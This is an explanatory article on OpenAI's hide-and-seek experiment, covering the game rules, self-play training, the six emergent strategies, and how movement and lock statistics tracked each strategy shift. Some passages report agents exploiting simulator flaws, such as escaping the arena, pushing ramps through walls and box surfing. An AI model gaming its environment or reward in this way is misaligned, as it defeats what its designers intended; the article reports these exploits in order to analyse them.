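# Strategy shifts in OpenAI's hide-and-seek training and the statistics that tracked them

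## What happened in the hide-and-seek experiment?

In September 2019, OpenAI published the results of an experiment in which small teams of simulated agents played hide-and-seek against each other hundreds of millions of times. The agents started with no skill at the game and were never rewarded for touching the movable boxes in the arena. By the end of training, the hiders were building shelters out of the boxes and fixing the other loose objects in place, and the seekers had learned two ways to get over a shelter's walls.

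Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, divided the training into six phases and named each after its new strategy: running and chasing, fort building, ramp use, ramp defence, box surfing and surf defence. Watching games is the most direct way to tell the phases apart, but the researchers expected it to become impractical as environments grew. Throughout training, they also tracked how far the agents moved the boxes and ramps and how many they locked in place. If they were right about watching, it matters how closely simple statistics like these follow a change of strategy, and whether any of them changes before the new strategy is obvious to someone watching. Almost every statistic refers to a rule of the game, so the rules come first.

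Baker and colleagues ran the experiment to get around a limit of ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a number (the reward) that scores the result, and gradually shifts towards the actions that scored higher. Somebody has to define the reward, and if it describes a particular task, such as turning a block in a robot hand, the program has little left to learn once it can do the task. One way round this is intrinsic motivation, which means rewarding a program for reaching situations that it has rarely met or that it predicts badly. Baker and colleagues thought that such methods worked poorly in complicated environments. They looked instead to evolution, where an improvement in one species changes the problem that its neighbours face, and they wanted a competitive game to have the same effect on its players. Baker told Synced (2019), an AI news outlet,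 that hide-and-seek was a fun place to start, mostly because its rules are simple.

### The game

The game takes place in an arena simulated by MuJoCo, a physics engine (software that calculates how solid bodies move and collide). Each game, called an episode, starts with a newly generated layout. Fixed walls divide the arena into rooms. The arena also contains 2 movable ramps and 3 to 9 movable boxes, at least 3 of which are elongated. Each episode has 1 to 3 hiders and 1 to 3 seekers.

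The walls are static in the published rules, although some press accounts, including Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*, describe them as movable. The confusion probably comes from the elongated boxes, which look a lot like wall panels once agents have lined them up. Readers can check this in OpenAI's released code, *Environment generation code for Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, where a single file defines this version of the game and several variants.

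To the physics engine an agent is a sphere. (The smiling, big-headed figures in OpenAI's videos are there for human viewers.) At every timestep an agent can do any combination of three things:

- It can move, by setting a force along each of the two horizontal axes and a torque that turns it.
- It can grab, which binds it to the closest object for as long as it keeps the grab switched on. The grab works like a weld, so the agent and the object then move as one body.
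- It can lock an object, which fixes a box or ramp where it stands.

Grabbing and locking only work on objects that are in front of the agent and within a small radius.

Two details of these actions matter a great deal. First, the simulator moves an agent, which has no legs or wheels, by applying the chosen force directly to its body, wherever the body is. Second, only the team that locked an object can unlock it. Locking doesn't otherwise change the object, so agents on either team can still bump into a locked ramp, hide behind it or climb it.

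Each agent sees only the objects and other agents that are in its line of sight and inside a 135-degree cone in front of it. It receives their positions and velocities, and the sizes of any boxes among them. It has 30 range sensors spaced evenly around its body, which work roughly like lidar. It also receives each agent's team and the time left in the preparation phase.

An episode lasts 240 timesteps. During the preparation phase, which takes up the first 96 timesteps (40 percent), the seekers cannot move and nobody earns any reward. This gives the hiders first access to nearly every object in the arena. In the main phase, the remaining 144 timesteps, the seekers can move and scoring starts. Every hider gets +1 and every seeker gets −1 when all the hiders are out of sight, and the signs reverse when any seeker sees a hider.

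In a game with three hiders and one seeker, if the seeker sees one hider for 44 timesteps and never sees the other two, the hiding team is hidden for 100 timesteps and exposed for 44. Each hider then scores 100 − 44 = 56, including the two who were never seen, and the seeker scores −56. If a shelter keeps all the hiders out of view for the whole main phase, each scores 144. Because teammates always share a score, a hider gains as much from hiding a teammate as from hiding itself.

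The game also penalizes agents for going too far outside the play area, presumably to stop them from escaping. Baker and colleagues report that agents were very good at exploiting small inaccuracies in the environment, and that some hiders ran away from the play area altogether while shielding themselves with boxes. Benson's *Scientists have created A.I. bots that can use tools and play hide-and-seek* describes another exploit, in which agents got rid of the ramps by pushing them through the outside walls at certain angles.

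These rules don't reward agents for moving, grabbing or locking anything. Objects affect the score only by changing lines of sight and the routes agents can take. OpenAI stressed this in its announcement, and it is why the later strategies attracted so much attention. If researchers reward a program for stacking boxes, they learn little about where tool use can come from when it stacks them.

### How the agents learned

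All the agents, both hiders and seekers, run copies of a single neural network with 1.6 million parameters, whose input includes the agent's role. "The seekers learn to use ramps" therefore means that the shared network changes what it does when it plays as a seeker. Each copy has its own observations and memory. Teammates cannot send each other messages, so when two hiders divide up a job, each acts on what it can see.

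The network trains by self-play. Its opponents improve as it does, so an agent nearly always faces opposition of about its own strength. In each episode, every player also has a 5 percent chance of running a randomly chosen older version of the network, a common way to make learned behaviour more robust. Self-play was an old method by 2019. As Quanta Magazine recounts, Gerald Tesauro of IBM had used it for a backgammon program that came to rival the best human players, and DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo had used it to beat Ke Jie in 2017. Wojciech Jaśkowski, a computer scientist at the Swiss firm Nnaisense, told the magazine that he saw "no groundbreaking methods" in the hide-and-seek work. That seems fair as a description of the algorithms, since OpenAI says it reused the training system behind OpenAI Five, its program for the video game Dota 2. The new part was the setting, a physical world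 with objects that agents could use or ignore.

The learning rule is Proximal Policy Optimization, or PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. After a batch of games, PPO estimates for each action how much better or worse things went than the agent could have expected in that situation. This difference is the advantage, A. The algorithm then makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely, but it limits the size of the change. If r is the probability that the updated network gives to an action, divided by the probability that the old network gave to it, PPO maximises the average of

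min( r·A, clip(r, 0.8, 1.2)·A )

where "clip" replaces any value of r below 0.8 or above 1.2 with the nearer of those two limits. Once an action has become 20 percent more likely, pushing it further in the same update brings no gain. A second network, the critic, supplies the estimate of what an agent could have expected. During training the critic has access to the full state of the arena, including everything that the agents themselves cannot see. It plays no part in the games.

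Clipping keeps each change to the network small, so a "shift" in strategy happens gradually. Each change is also based on many games. The training buffer holds 320,000 snippets of ten timesteps, about as much play as 13,000 complete episodes. Agents don't plan a response to the other side between games, so a new behaviour has to appear by chance in some games, score better than what the agents usually do, and become more frequent over many updates.

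A hider that locks a box at the very start of a game earns nothing for at least 96 timesteps, and this delay makes learning harder. The algorithm discounts rewards by a factor of 0.998 per timestep, so a point that arrives 96 timesteps later still counts for 0.998^96, or about 82 percent, of an immediate one. Training can therefore reinforce work in the preparation phase, provided that the procedure manages to connect the lock with the later points.

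An autocurriculum is a sequence of new problems that competing agents create for one another by adapting. The term comes from a March 2019 manifesto by four DeepMind researchers, including Joel Leibo. Nobody writes the problems in hide-and-seek or orders them by difficulty, as a teacher would with exercises. When the hiders learn to shut themselves in, the seekers' problem changes from finding and chasing them to getting past a barrier, though the rules stay the same. In an interview with Quanta Magazine, Baker compared the process to a useful mutation, which "creates pressure for all the other organisms to adapt".

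The strategy shifts can continue only if each new strategy makes the opponents' current behaviour score badly and leaves a counter that they can find by chance. A hiding method with no possible counter would end the sequence.

### The six strategies

Baker and colleagues published snapshots of one typical game for each strategy, from which it is possible to follow the order of the moves.

At first the agents scurry about, sometimes backwards. Seekers then learn to search for hiders and chase them, while hiders learn to flee and try to keep a wall or a loose object between themselves and the nearest seeker. Neither team uses tools deliberately. Both teams do better than they would by moving randomly, but the hiders remain vulnerable because a wall blocks the view from only one side and a seeker can walk round it. The preparation phase also helps the hiders little, since they can use it to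 run but the seekers then come after them. Hiders could gain much more by closing off the open sides of a hiding place, because an arrangement that seekers could not walk round would earn a point on every timestep.

The hiders build forts. In the published example, they use the preparation phase to bring three boxes together and are inside the enclosure before the seekers can move. In other games, they save effort by pushing boxes against existing walls. They put a team lock on each box so that the seekers can't drag it away for the rest of the game. When there are several hiders, each often brings its own box, which helps them finish within the 96 timesteps available. Skill at chasing doesn't help the seekers against a good fort, and they lose a point on every timestep unless they find a way in.

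Forts have no roof, so seekers can use a ramp to get in. In the example of ramp use, a fort made of two boxes and a stretch of interior wall protects two hiders when the main phase begins. One seeker then drags a ramp to the fort, climbs it and jumps in. The locks on the boxes make no difference, because the seeker never needs to move a box. This is hard to learn because the seeker has to move the ramp in the right direction, leave it against the wall at a usable angle and then climb it, and the score does not change until a hider comes into view at the end. Baker and colleagues think that the agents need so much experience because the reward is not directly aligned with the resulting behaviour, as ramp use illustrates. Once seekers learn to use ramps, a closed fort no longer protects hiders as long as a loose ramp remains in the arena.

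The hiders respond with ramp defence, which takes place entirely in the preparation phase. They drag the ramps to the edge of the play area, lock them there, and only then build a fort at a safe distance. Locking the ramps stops the seekers from bringing one to the fort. The hiders move them away first because the seekers can still climb a locked ramp, and could use one next to the fort to get in. The hiders have to fit all this into the same 96 timesteps as the building work, but they already know how to drag and lock boxes, which may be why they learned ramp defence quickly. The strategy appears to leave the seekers no way into the fort, since the ramps are locked too far away and, as Quanta Magazine notes, the boxes are too high to climb without one. The researchers thought that the sequence of strategies would end there.

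It did not, because the hiders had left some boxes unlocked. In the published example of box surfing, a single hider has locked both ramps and shut itself into a fort made of two boxes and an interior wall. Once the main phase begins, the seeker proceeds as follows:

1. It grabs a loose square box and drags it to one of the locked ramps.
2. It goes up the ramp and jumps from there onto the top of the box.
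3. It rides the box across the arena to the edge of the fort.
4. It jumps down inside.

The third step looks impossible, and outside a simulator it would be. A person who stands on a crate and pulls at its handles goes nowhere, because her feet push the crate one way just as hard as her hands pull it the other way. To get the crate moving she needs to push against something that is not part of the crate, usually the floor. The agents in the game have no such need. Their move action is a force that the simulator applies to the agent's body from outside, as if an invisible hand were pushing it, and there is no check on whether the body is touching the ground. The grab, meanwhile, holds agent and box together. So if the agent has mass m, the box has mass M, the move action supplies a horizontal force F, and friction with the floor resists with a force f, the pair accelerates at

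(F − f) / (m + M)

An agent that has grabbed a box can apply force to itself, and the box moves with it. This works whether the agent is standing on the floor or on top of the box, though the friction changes somewhat when it is on top.

Baker and colleagues list surfing among the cases where agents exploited small inaccuracies in the design of the environment. A designer who had thought of it could have switched off the move action for agents that are not on the ground. But surfing is also a real strategy within the rules as they stood, and it defeats the previous defence of locking the ramps. A locked ramp can't be moved but can still be climbed, so a seeker can use it to get onto a loose box and then ride the box to the fort. A seeker on a box is also high enough to look over walls. Since the seekers' reward depends on seeing hiders, a surfer can start to score before it lands in the fort.

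In surf defence, the hiders respond by locking both ramps and all the boxes during the preparation phase and building a fort out of three boxes. When the seekers are free to move, they have no loose box to ride, and in the published example they never get in.

This defence takes a lot of time. In a layout with nine boxes and two ramps, a lone hider would have fewer than nine timesteps for each object, and would also have to build the fort in that time. Baker and colleagues found that teams of two hiders locked 25 percent more boxes than single hiders did, and teams of three locked 36 percent more. They also think that teams with one or two hiders often run out of time before they have locked all the boxes. So even in the sixth phase, many games still have at least one unlocked box. A strategy phase describes what the agents have learned to do, though they don't manage it in every episode.

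The earlier skills also remain in use. Hiders that defend against surfing still build forts and lock ramps, and seekers that surf still need a ramp to climb. Each phase mostly adds to a routine that the team already has. The seekers have no recorded counter to surf defence. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that the space of strategies in this environment is bounded, and they think training is unlikely to go beyond the six.

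### When each strategy appeared

Baker and colleagues give approximate times for the first four new strategies after running and chasing. Forts came after 25 million episodes, ramp use after another 75 million, ramp defence 10 million after that, and box surfing after 380 million in total. They give no figure for surf defence, but Quanta Magazine, whose reporter interviewed Baker, puts it at 458 million games. In the table, the totals for ramp use and ramp defence are sums of the reported intervals, and the last two intervals are differences between the reported totals.

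| Strategy phase | Team with the new strategy | Episodes since the previous phase began | Total episodes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Running and chasing | both | – | from early in training |
| Fort building | hiders | – | about 25 million |
| Ramp use | seekers | about 75 million | about 100 million |
| Ramp defence | hiders | about 10 million | about 110 million |
| Box surfing | seekers | about 270 million | 380 million |
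| Surf defence | hiders | about 78 million | 458 million (Quanta Magazine) |

The new strategies appeared at very uneven intervals. Well over half of the whole sequence lies between ramp defence and box surfing. No new strategy appeared during that stretch, and an observer could reasonably have concluded that training was finished. In both of the later exchanges, the seekers took much longer to find a way in than the hiders took to block it. This may be because a defence mostly extends what the hiders already do, such as locking one more object, while an attack needs several unfamiliar steps in the right order. But two exchanges are not much evidence for a general rule.

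Baker told Benson that nearly 500 million games took place within five days, with around 4,000 running in parallel.

The times are also less exact than they look. Quanta Magazine put surfing at "almost 390 million" games, while the researchers wrote 380 million, a difference that could easily be rounding. The paper itself contains a larger discrepancy. In a separate experiment on the effect of scale, Baker and colleagues found that their default model needed 132.3 million episodes, or 31.7 billion frames, over 34 hours to reach ramp defence. The intervals in their account of the six strategies add up to about 110 million episodes for the same event.

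The difference between the two figures, 132.3 million and 458 million episodes, is unexplained. At 240 timesteps each, 132.3 million episodes come to about 31.7 billion frames, so the units are consistent. The speed also looks right, since at 132.3 million episodes in 34 hours, 458 million would take a little under five days, which agrees with what Baker told Benson. The figures may come from different training runs, or the lower one may mark the first clear signs of ramp defence and the higher one the point where the hiders did it reliably. Neither passage defines when a strategy counts as reached, so it is hard to choose between these explanations.

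The two dates for ramp defence are 22 million episodes apart, more than twice the interval between ramp use and ramp defence. This discrepancy of about 20 percent matters to anyone who wants to know whether a count changed before or after the hiders began to defend against ramps, though it would hardly matter for most other purposes.

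## What did the movement and lock counts measure?

Baker and colleagues published eight curves showing how far the agents moved objects and how many objects they locked, with separate curves for boxes and ramps and for the preparation phase and the game. Ingmar Kanitscheider, one of the paper's authors, created the statistics for this environment. A program can compute all of them from the objects' positions and whether they are locked, so nobody has to watch a game or decide what qualifies as a fort.

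### The eight statistics for one episode

Number the moments of an episode from 0 to 240, so that the preparation phase ends at timestep 96. For an object i, let m_i(a, b) be the distance that it moves between timesteps a and b. Let c_i(t) be 1 if the object is locked at timestep t and 0 if it is loose. The game figures for movement start from some timestep s, which could be either 0 or 96. The eight statistics are then:

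| Curve | Value for one episode |
| --- | --- |
| Maximum box movement, preparation | largest m_i(0, 96) among the boxes |
| Maximum box movement, game | largest m_i(s, 240) among the boxes |
| Maximum ramp movement, preparation | largest m_i(0, 96) among the ramps |
| Maximum ramp movement, game | largest m_i(s, 240) among the ramps |
| Boxes locked, preparation | sum of c_i(96) over the boxes |
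| Boxes locked, game | sum of c_i(240) over the boxes |
| Ramps locked, preparation | sum of c_i(96) over the ramps |
| Ramps locked, game | sum of c_i(240) over the ramps |

Each movement statistic comes from a single object, the box or ramp that moved farthest. Each lock count covers all the boxes or all the ramps, but only at one moment. At every timestep, agents choose whether to lock. If a hider within reach of a box its team has locked doesn't choose to lock, the box comes loose. Agents can therefore lock and unlock the same box several times in an episode, but the counts include only its state at timesteps 96 and 240.

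### What counts as movement, and when does the game start?

There are two natural ways to define m_i. One is net displacement, the straight-line distance between where an object starts and where it ends up. If x_i(t) is the object's position at timestep t, then

m_i(a, b) = |x_i(b) − x_i(a)|

The other is path length, which adds up the distance covered in every timestep:

m_i(a, b) = |x_i(a+1) − x_i(a)| + |x_i(a+2) − x_i(a+1)| + … + |x_i(b) − x_i(b−1)|

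If a hider drags a box 5 m away and then brings it back, the net displacement is 0 and the path length is 10 m. Net displacement also has a practical limit. Agents lose 10 points for going outside an 18-metre square, so they have little reason to leave a box more than about 25 m (the square's diagonal) from where it started. Path length has no such limit, and it grows whenever agents jostle a loose box back and forth.

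The starting point s is also ambiguous. According to the caption, two of the movement curves cover the preparation phase and the other two cover movement "during the game". Read plainly, the game is the whole episode, so s = 0. But in the main text, Baker and colleagues twice describe the same statistics as movement in the main phase, which would make s = 96.

The wording doesn't settle either question. The first place to look for an answer is hide_and_seek.py, which the documentation for *Environment generation code for Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* identifies as the environment in the paper.

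Net displacement from the start of the episode seems the most likely combination. It fits the caption and is the simplest to compute, since a program needs the objects' positions at only three moments (0, 96 and 240). Baker and colleagues also use the label "net box movement" in a separate plot, for agents trained with intrinsic motivation. The other combinations remain possible, because that plot comes from a different experiment and Baker and colleagues are unlikely to have written "main phase" twice by accident.

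### From one episode to a curve

A point on a curve combines many episodes. Let y_e be any one of the eight statistics in episode e, and let E_k(n) be the set of episodes that the researchers sampled from seed k (one of three independent training runs) at stage n of training. The value for that seed is

Y_k(n) = (sum of y_e over the episodes in E_k(n)) / (number of episodes in E_k(n))

and the main curve is the average over the three seeds:

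Y(n) = (Y_1(n) + Y_2(n) + Y_3(n)) / 3

The caption mentions only the average over seeds and gives no number of episodes per point. The average over episodes is an inference from the training setup, which runs thousands of games at once.

The plot also has a dotted line for each seed, so readers can see where the three runs differ, but it doesn't show individual episodes. An average maximum of 5 m could mean that the agents moved a box 5 m in every episode, or that they moved one 10 m in half the episodes and didn't move any in the other half.

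### An invented episode

Suppose that two hiders and one seeker play in an arena with three boxes, A, B and C, and two ramps, P and Q. The episode goes as follows:

1. In the preparation phase, the hiders drag ramp P 4 m in a straight line and lock it. They lock ramp Q where it stands.
2. One hider drags box A 3 m east and then 4 m north, to get round an interior wall, and locks it. Box A is now 5 m from where it started, after travelling 7 m.
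3. The other hider drags box B 2 m in a straight line and locks it, which closes the fort. Nobody has touched box C, which happens to stand beside ramp P.
4. In the main phase, the seeker climbs ramp P, steps onto box C and surfs it 3 m in a straight line to the fort. It locks the box there and jumps in.

The episode gives these values, with both possible starting points for the game figures:

| Statistic | With net displacement | With path length |
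| --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum box movement, preparation | 5 m | 7 m |
| Maximum box movement, game (whole episode) | 5 m | 7 m |
| Maximum box movement, game (main phase only) | 3 m | 3 m |
| Maximum ramp movement, preparation | 4 m | 4 m |
| Maximum ramp movement, game (whole episode) | 4 m | 4 m |
| Maximum ramp movement, game (main phase only) | 0 m | 0 m |
| Boxes locked, preparation | 2 | 2 |
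| Boxes locked, game | 3 | 3 |
| Ramps locked, preparation | 2 | 2 |
| Ramps locked, game | 2 | 2 |

If the game figure covers the whole episode, surfing doesn't change it here, because the seeker moved box C only 3 m and the hiders had already moved box A farther. With net displacement, the seeker would have to ride more than 5 m to raise the maximum, and a 6 m ride would raise it by only 1 m. Baker and colleagues report only a slight increase in box movement as the seekers learned to surf, which is roughly what this kind of masking would produce. But a main-phase figure would also rise only slightly if seekers surfed in a small share of episodes, so the result isn't strong evidence for the whole-episode reading.

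If the game figure covers only the main phase, the ride counts as its full 3 m. But the figure is a maximum, so a longer move can still hide the ride. If an agent had dragged another loose box 4 m after the seekers were free to move, the maximum would have been 4 m with or without the surfing.

Subtracting the preparation figure from the whole-episode figure doesn't give the main-phase movement either. In this example, the difference is 5 − 5 = 0, although the seeker moved a box 3 m. Subtraction would work if both figures were path lengths for the same box, but they are maxima and can come from different boxes.

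The lock count for boxes rises from 2 to 3 between the end of preparation and the end of the episode because the seeker locks a third box on its way into the hiders' fort. Someone who saw only the curves might attribute the increase to more thorough work by the hiders.

### What the numbers leave out

The invented episode involves most of the information that the eight statistics discard:

- **Who moved the object.** In the preparation phase it must have been a hider, because the seekers can't move. In the main phase it could be anyone. The end-of-episode lock counts also combine the two teams, even though the simulator has to keep track of who locked each object to enforce the rule about unlocking.
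- **Direction.** A seeker that drags a ramp 4 m towards a fort and a hider that drags it 4 m away add the same amount to the ramp's movement.
- **Which object it was.** The maximum may come from a wall of the fort in one episode and from an irrelevant box in the next. It also makes no difference whether the box is square or elongated.
- **Whether an agent stood on it.** A seeker that surfs a box 3 m and a seeker that drags it 3 m along the floor produce the same value.

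Baker and colleagues acknowledge that absolute movement doesn't show which way the agents went, and they use this as their example of how statistics designed for one environment can be ambiguous. OpenAI's announcement repeats the caveat. Both the paper and the announcement add that designing good enough statistics will become difficult and costly as environments grow.

The researchers could easily have measured direction too in this game. For instance, they could have tracked the change in a ramp's distance from the nearest hider, which would be negative when a seeker brings a ramp to a fort and positive when hiders take one away. But to choose that statistic, someone has to know already that the distance between ramps and hiders matters, which is much less obvious before watching the agents use ramps than after.

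Taking a maximum also discards the number of objects that moved. Dragging one box 5 m produces the same figure as dragging nine boxes 5 m each. If the statistic uses the position of a box's centre, it largely excludes rotation, so a hider could turn an elongated box to close a doorway and add almost nothing to the box's measured movement.

The lock counts don't measure how the boxes are arranged. Three locked boxes scattered around the arena count the same as three that form a shelter. A high lock count is therefore evidence of fort building only alongside other signs of it, such as a video of a game.

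The maximum is still better than the average for telling whether agents moved any box a long way, because the number of boxes varies between episodes and agents leave many of them alone. If hiders drag one box 5 m, the average movement per box is about 1.7 m in an arena with three boxes and about 0.6 m in an arena with nine, but the maximum is 5 m in both.

### Random numbers of boxes and agents

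The maximum also depends somewhat on the number of boxes, since more boxes give more chances of a long move. If each box independently moved a random distance between 0 and 6 m, the largest movement would average 4.5 m with three boxes and 5.4 m with nine. Lock counts depend much more on the number of boxes, because agents can lock only the boxes present in the arena.

Suppose, for simplicity, that every number of boxes from 3 to 9 is equally likely. The average is then 6 boxes, and the lock count can't average more than 6 even if the hiders lock everything in every game. Below that ceiling, very different behaviour can lead to the same average. Each of the following would give an average of 3 locked boxes:

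| What the hiders do | Average boxes locked | Episodes with no loose box |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lock exactly three boxes in every episode | 3 | about 14% |
| Lock each box with a probability of one half | 3 | about 3.5% |
| Lock every box in half the episodes and none in the rest | 3 | 50% |

The right-hand column matters most for surf defence, in which the hiders leave no box loose. The average number of locked boxes doesn't show how often they manage that. The researchers could have used the same data to calculate the share of episodes with no loose box.

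Ramp counts are simpler to interpret because every episode has exactly two ramps. If the average number of locked ramps is 1.8, the hiders must have locked both in 80 to 90 percent of episodes. The figure is 80 percent if they locked one ramp in each of the remaining episodes, and 90 percent if they locked none. An average near 2 therefore shows that the hiders usually lock both ramps, but not that they first move them to a safe distance.

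The lock count also combines teams of different sizes, and larger teams lock more boxes. Baker and colleagues found that teams of two and three lock 25 and 36 percent more boxes than single hiders. If all three team sizes are equally common, the combined average is about 20 percent above the figure for single hiders, and teams of three lock about 13 percent more than the combined average. A rise of a third of a box in that average could come from teams of three locking one more box in every game while the smaller teams play as before, or from teams of all sizes locking one more box in a third of their games.

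As long as the researchers draw the numbers of boxes and agents the same way throughout training, mixing games with different numbers of each doesn't by itself create a trend in the average lock count. If the average rises by more than chance would explain, the agents have changed how they play. But the average alone can't show which teams have changed, or whether they now leave the seekers without a box to ride.

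## Did the counts change before, during or after each shift?

The published evidence suggests that the counts changed during the shifts. For four of the five transitions, Baker and colleagues describe a movement or lock statistic that rose while the agents were learning the new strategy. They describe none for ramp defence, although hiders could hardly have adopted it without raising the ramp statistics for the preparation phase. They mention no statistic that rose before a strategy appeared, but they didn't test for one, and their plot is too coarse to rule out a lead of a few million episodes, or about an hour of training in this experiment.

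### Three dates for one shift

A new strategy can be dated in at least three ways: by when an agent first used it in a game, when it spread to other games, or when the researchers noticed it. These dates can be far apart.

Nobody knows when a seeker first surfed on a box. Agents choose their actions partly at random, and the simulator's rules allowed surfing from the start, so it may have happened by accident long before the 380 million episodes that Baker and colleagues report for surfing. If chance produced one surf in every ten million episodes, there would have been 38 by then. One such accident changes the network very little, even if the seeker scores, because a single episode is a minute part of the data used for each update, and the next update may push the network the other way.

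A strategy spreads once it scores well often enough for the updates to keep reinforcing it. One could date the spread by a threshold, such as the point at which half of all games contain the strategy, but surfing might never reach that point, because seekers don't need to surf when the hiders fail to build a fort and can't surf when the hiders lock every box. Baker and colleagues name no threshold. Their dates probably fall somewhere in the period of spreading, and may fall early in it, since they write in a footnote that small teams of hiders often lacked the time to carry out surf defence even after its "discovery".

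When a researcher notices a new strategy depends on how many games they watch and how often they check. Someone who watches 50 games has about a 40 percent chance of seeing box surfing if it happens in 1 percent of games, and is almost certain to see it if it happens in 10 percent. Baker's team hasn't published when it noticed each strategy. The reported 132.3 million episodes in 34 hours come to nearly 4 million an hour, so the hiders learned to counter ramps only about two and a half hours after the seekers learned to use them. A researcher who checked on the training every morning could have missed the whole ramp-use phase.

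An average over many games can't reflect the first surf, but it can rise as surfing spreads, and may well do so before the researchers notice anything if they aren't watching. The published curves could help answer the remaining question of whether any of them began to rise before the strategy it tracked began to spread.

If one part of a strategy earns reward by itself, training would reinforce that part first, and a count that records it would rise before the complete strategy was visible. If the parts earn reward only when an agent combines them, training wouldn't reinforce any of them separately, and the count should rise only with the strategy. The five transitions differ a lot in how much reward their parts earn separately.

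### The five transitions

**Fort building.** When hiders start to build forts, the farthest movement of any box during the preparation phase should rise, and so should the number of boxes locked at the end of that phase. Baker and colleagues report that hiders moved and locked boxes "much more" than before, wording stronger than they use for any other transition. The change clearly came from the hiders, since only they can move during preparation.

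Box movement could have started to rise before the hiders built anything recognizable as a fort. A single box between a hider and a seeker blocks some of the view, and hiders in the running-and-chasing phase were already trying to keep loose objects between themselves and the seekers, so training could have reinforced dragging boxes early. Locking a box only helps once it stands somewhere useful. If forts developed gradually, box movement should therefore have started to rise before the lock count did. Baker and colleagues mention the two rises together and don't say which came first.

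**Ramp use.** Here the statistic to look at is ramp movement in the main phase, when the seekers are free, and Baker and colleagues report that it increased. The preparation curve for ramps makes a useful comparison. Seekers can't affect it, so if ramp movement rises in the main phase and stays level in preparation, seekers are the likely cause. (Hiders can also move ramps in the main phase, but a hider inside a fort has little reason to.)

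Ramp movement was less likely to increase before this shift. A seeker gains nothing from dragging a ramp halfway to a fort, so training shouldn't have favoured ramp dragging until some seekers were also climbing in. Baker and colleagues say ramp movement increased while seekers learned to "move and use" ramps, treating the two skills as one.

The hiders' response should then have ended the increase. Once hiders lock both ramps during preparation, ramp movement in the main phase has to fall towards zero, so ramp use would have left a bump about 10 million episodes wide. If the game curve covers the whole episode rather than just the main phase, it would have stayed high after the bump, because the hiders were now dragging the ramps away. A high value on that curve late in training is therefore not evidence that seekers are still carrying ramps to forts.

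Baker and colleagues write that "many" stages correspond to changes in how agents handle objects, but they don't include ramp defence in their examples. Their plot does contain the two curves that should change with this strategy, ramp movement and ramps locked, both for the preparation phase. These measure the strategy almost exactly, since it consists of dragging the ramps away and locking them.

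We can estimate how much these counts should rise. Suppose the play area fills the 18-metre square, ramps start at random places, and hiders take each ramp to the nearest edge. The ramp that travels farther would then move 4.2 m on average, and more if hiders chose an edge far from their fort. The number of locked ramps would approach 2, the maximum. The evidence that these counts rose with ramp defence is therefore mostly the description of ramp defence itself, which makes the rise close to certain but doesn't show exactly when it happened.

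The lock count may have started rising shortly before the shift. Locking a ramp where it stands stops the seekers from bringing it to the fort, which helps the hiders unless the ramp is already next to the fort. Training could have reinforced this before hiders learned to drag ramps away before locking them. Ramp movement could also have risen without locking. Captions in Quanta Magazine's article describe hiders responding to ramps either by locking them or by hiding them inside the fort. Hiders who took a ramp inside would add to ramp movement but possibly not to the lock count.

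**Box surfing.** Surfing should increase box movement in the main phase. Baker and colleagues report a "slight increase" but don't give its size. The increase may be slight partly because the statistic records only the box that moved farthest, so it leaves out a surfed box's movement when another box moved farther.

The route of a surfed box could also have kept the figure low, because seekers take the box out to the locked ramps and then ride it back. Suppose a box starts 2 m from the fort, and a seeker drags it 7 m straight out to a ramp and then rides it 9 m back to the fort wall. The box has travelled 16 m but ends only 2 m from where it started. If the statistic measures net displacement, which seems likely, surfing could have become quite common and still have raised the curve only slightly. The published description is equally consistent with surfing having been rare.

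The counts are unlikely to have changed before box surfing emerged, for the same reason as with ramps. Seekers gain nothing from bringing a box to a locked ramp unless they then climb onto the box and ride it. Box surfing surprised the researchers most, and it has the weakest reported trace in the counts.

**Surf defence.** Baker and colleagues report that the number of boxes locked in the preparation phase increased as the hiders learned to lock them all. Of the later transitions, this is the one where it seems most plausible that the count changed before the named phase began. Each extra locked box leaves the seekers with one fewer to ride, and in some games leaves none within easy reach of a ramp. Hiders can therefore gain from locking four boxes instead of three, long before they manage to lock every box. A viewer who dated the strategy from the first games with no loose box would place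 it after the count began to rise.

Any such lead would still have come after the seekers started surfing, since until then the hiders had little reason to lock boxes they weren't using. People watching the count could have seen the hiders' response coming at some point in the roughly 78 million episodes between the two phases, but they could not have used it to predict surfing.

| New strategy | Statistic that should respond | Change that Baker and colleagues report | Timing | How firm |
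| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fort building | Box movement and boxes locked, preparation | Both much higher | During; box movement may have started earlier | The rise is firm, the timing is not |
| Ramp use | Ramp movement, main phase | Higher | During | The rise is fairly firm; the phase is too short to date it well |
| Ramp defence | Ramp movement and ramps locked, preparation | None described | During, judging by what the strategy involves | The rise is close to certain, but inferred |
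| Box surfing | Box movement, main phase | Slightly higher | During at best | Weak |
| Surf defence | Boxes locked, preparation | Higher | During; may have started before hiders could lock every box | The rise is firm, the timing is not |

None of the five shifts looks like a case where the count changed only after the strategy had spread. This isn't surprising, because each statistic measures something agents physically do when they carry out the strategy.

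### How far to trust the timing

The conclusion that the counts changed during each shift rests mostly on Baker and colleagues' statement that the statistics changed "as" the agents learned each strategy. Learning a strategy took millions of episodes, and the statement is equally consistent with a count that rose at the beginning, middle or end of that period. They don't estimate a lead or lag, and nothing indicates that they meant the statement to settle the order.

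"Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula" doesn't explain how the boundaries between the six phases were chosen. Its plot of the statistics marks the phases, so a reader can see whether a curve rises near a boundary. If somebody watched games without looking at the curves and decided that hiders were building forts from 25 million episodes on, then a jump in box locking at the same point is a real finding. But if the boundary was placed where box locking jumped, the two had to match, and the plot could not have shown the count changing before or after the shift.

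Some details point towards the second possibility. Baker and colleagues caption the plot as showing statistics "used to track stages of emergence", which would fit curves that helped to define the stages. In their experiment on scale, they also reported how many episodes it took to reach ramp defence with different batch sizes (the amount of play behind each update). OpenAI adds that runs with batches of 8,000 and 16,000 snippets never reached it in the episodes allowed. The researchers therefore needed a way to decide whether and when the hiders in each run had learned to defend against ramps. Watching games from every stage of every run would have been slow, whereas a threshold on the number of locked ramps would have been easy to code. They may have used such a threshold, though this is a guess. If they did, ramp defence coincides with ramp locking by definition.

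There is also a case for the first possibility. Somebody must have watched games to describe the two later strategies, since no lock or movement statistic shows that a seeker is standing on a box. Most likely, the researchers recognised the strategies by watching and used the curves to decide roughly where each began. The agreement between counts and phases would then be partly a finding, but nobody outside the team can tell how large a part.

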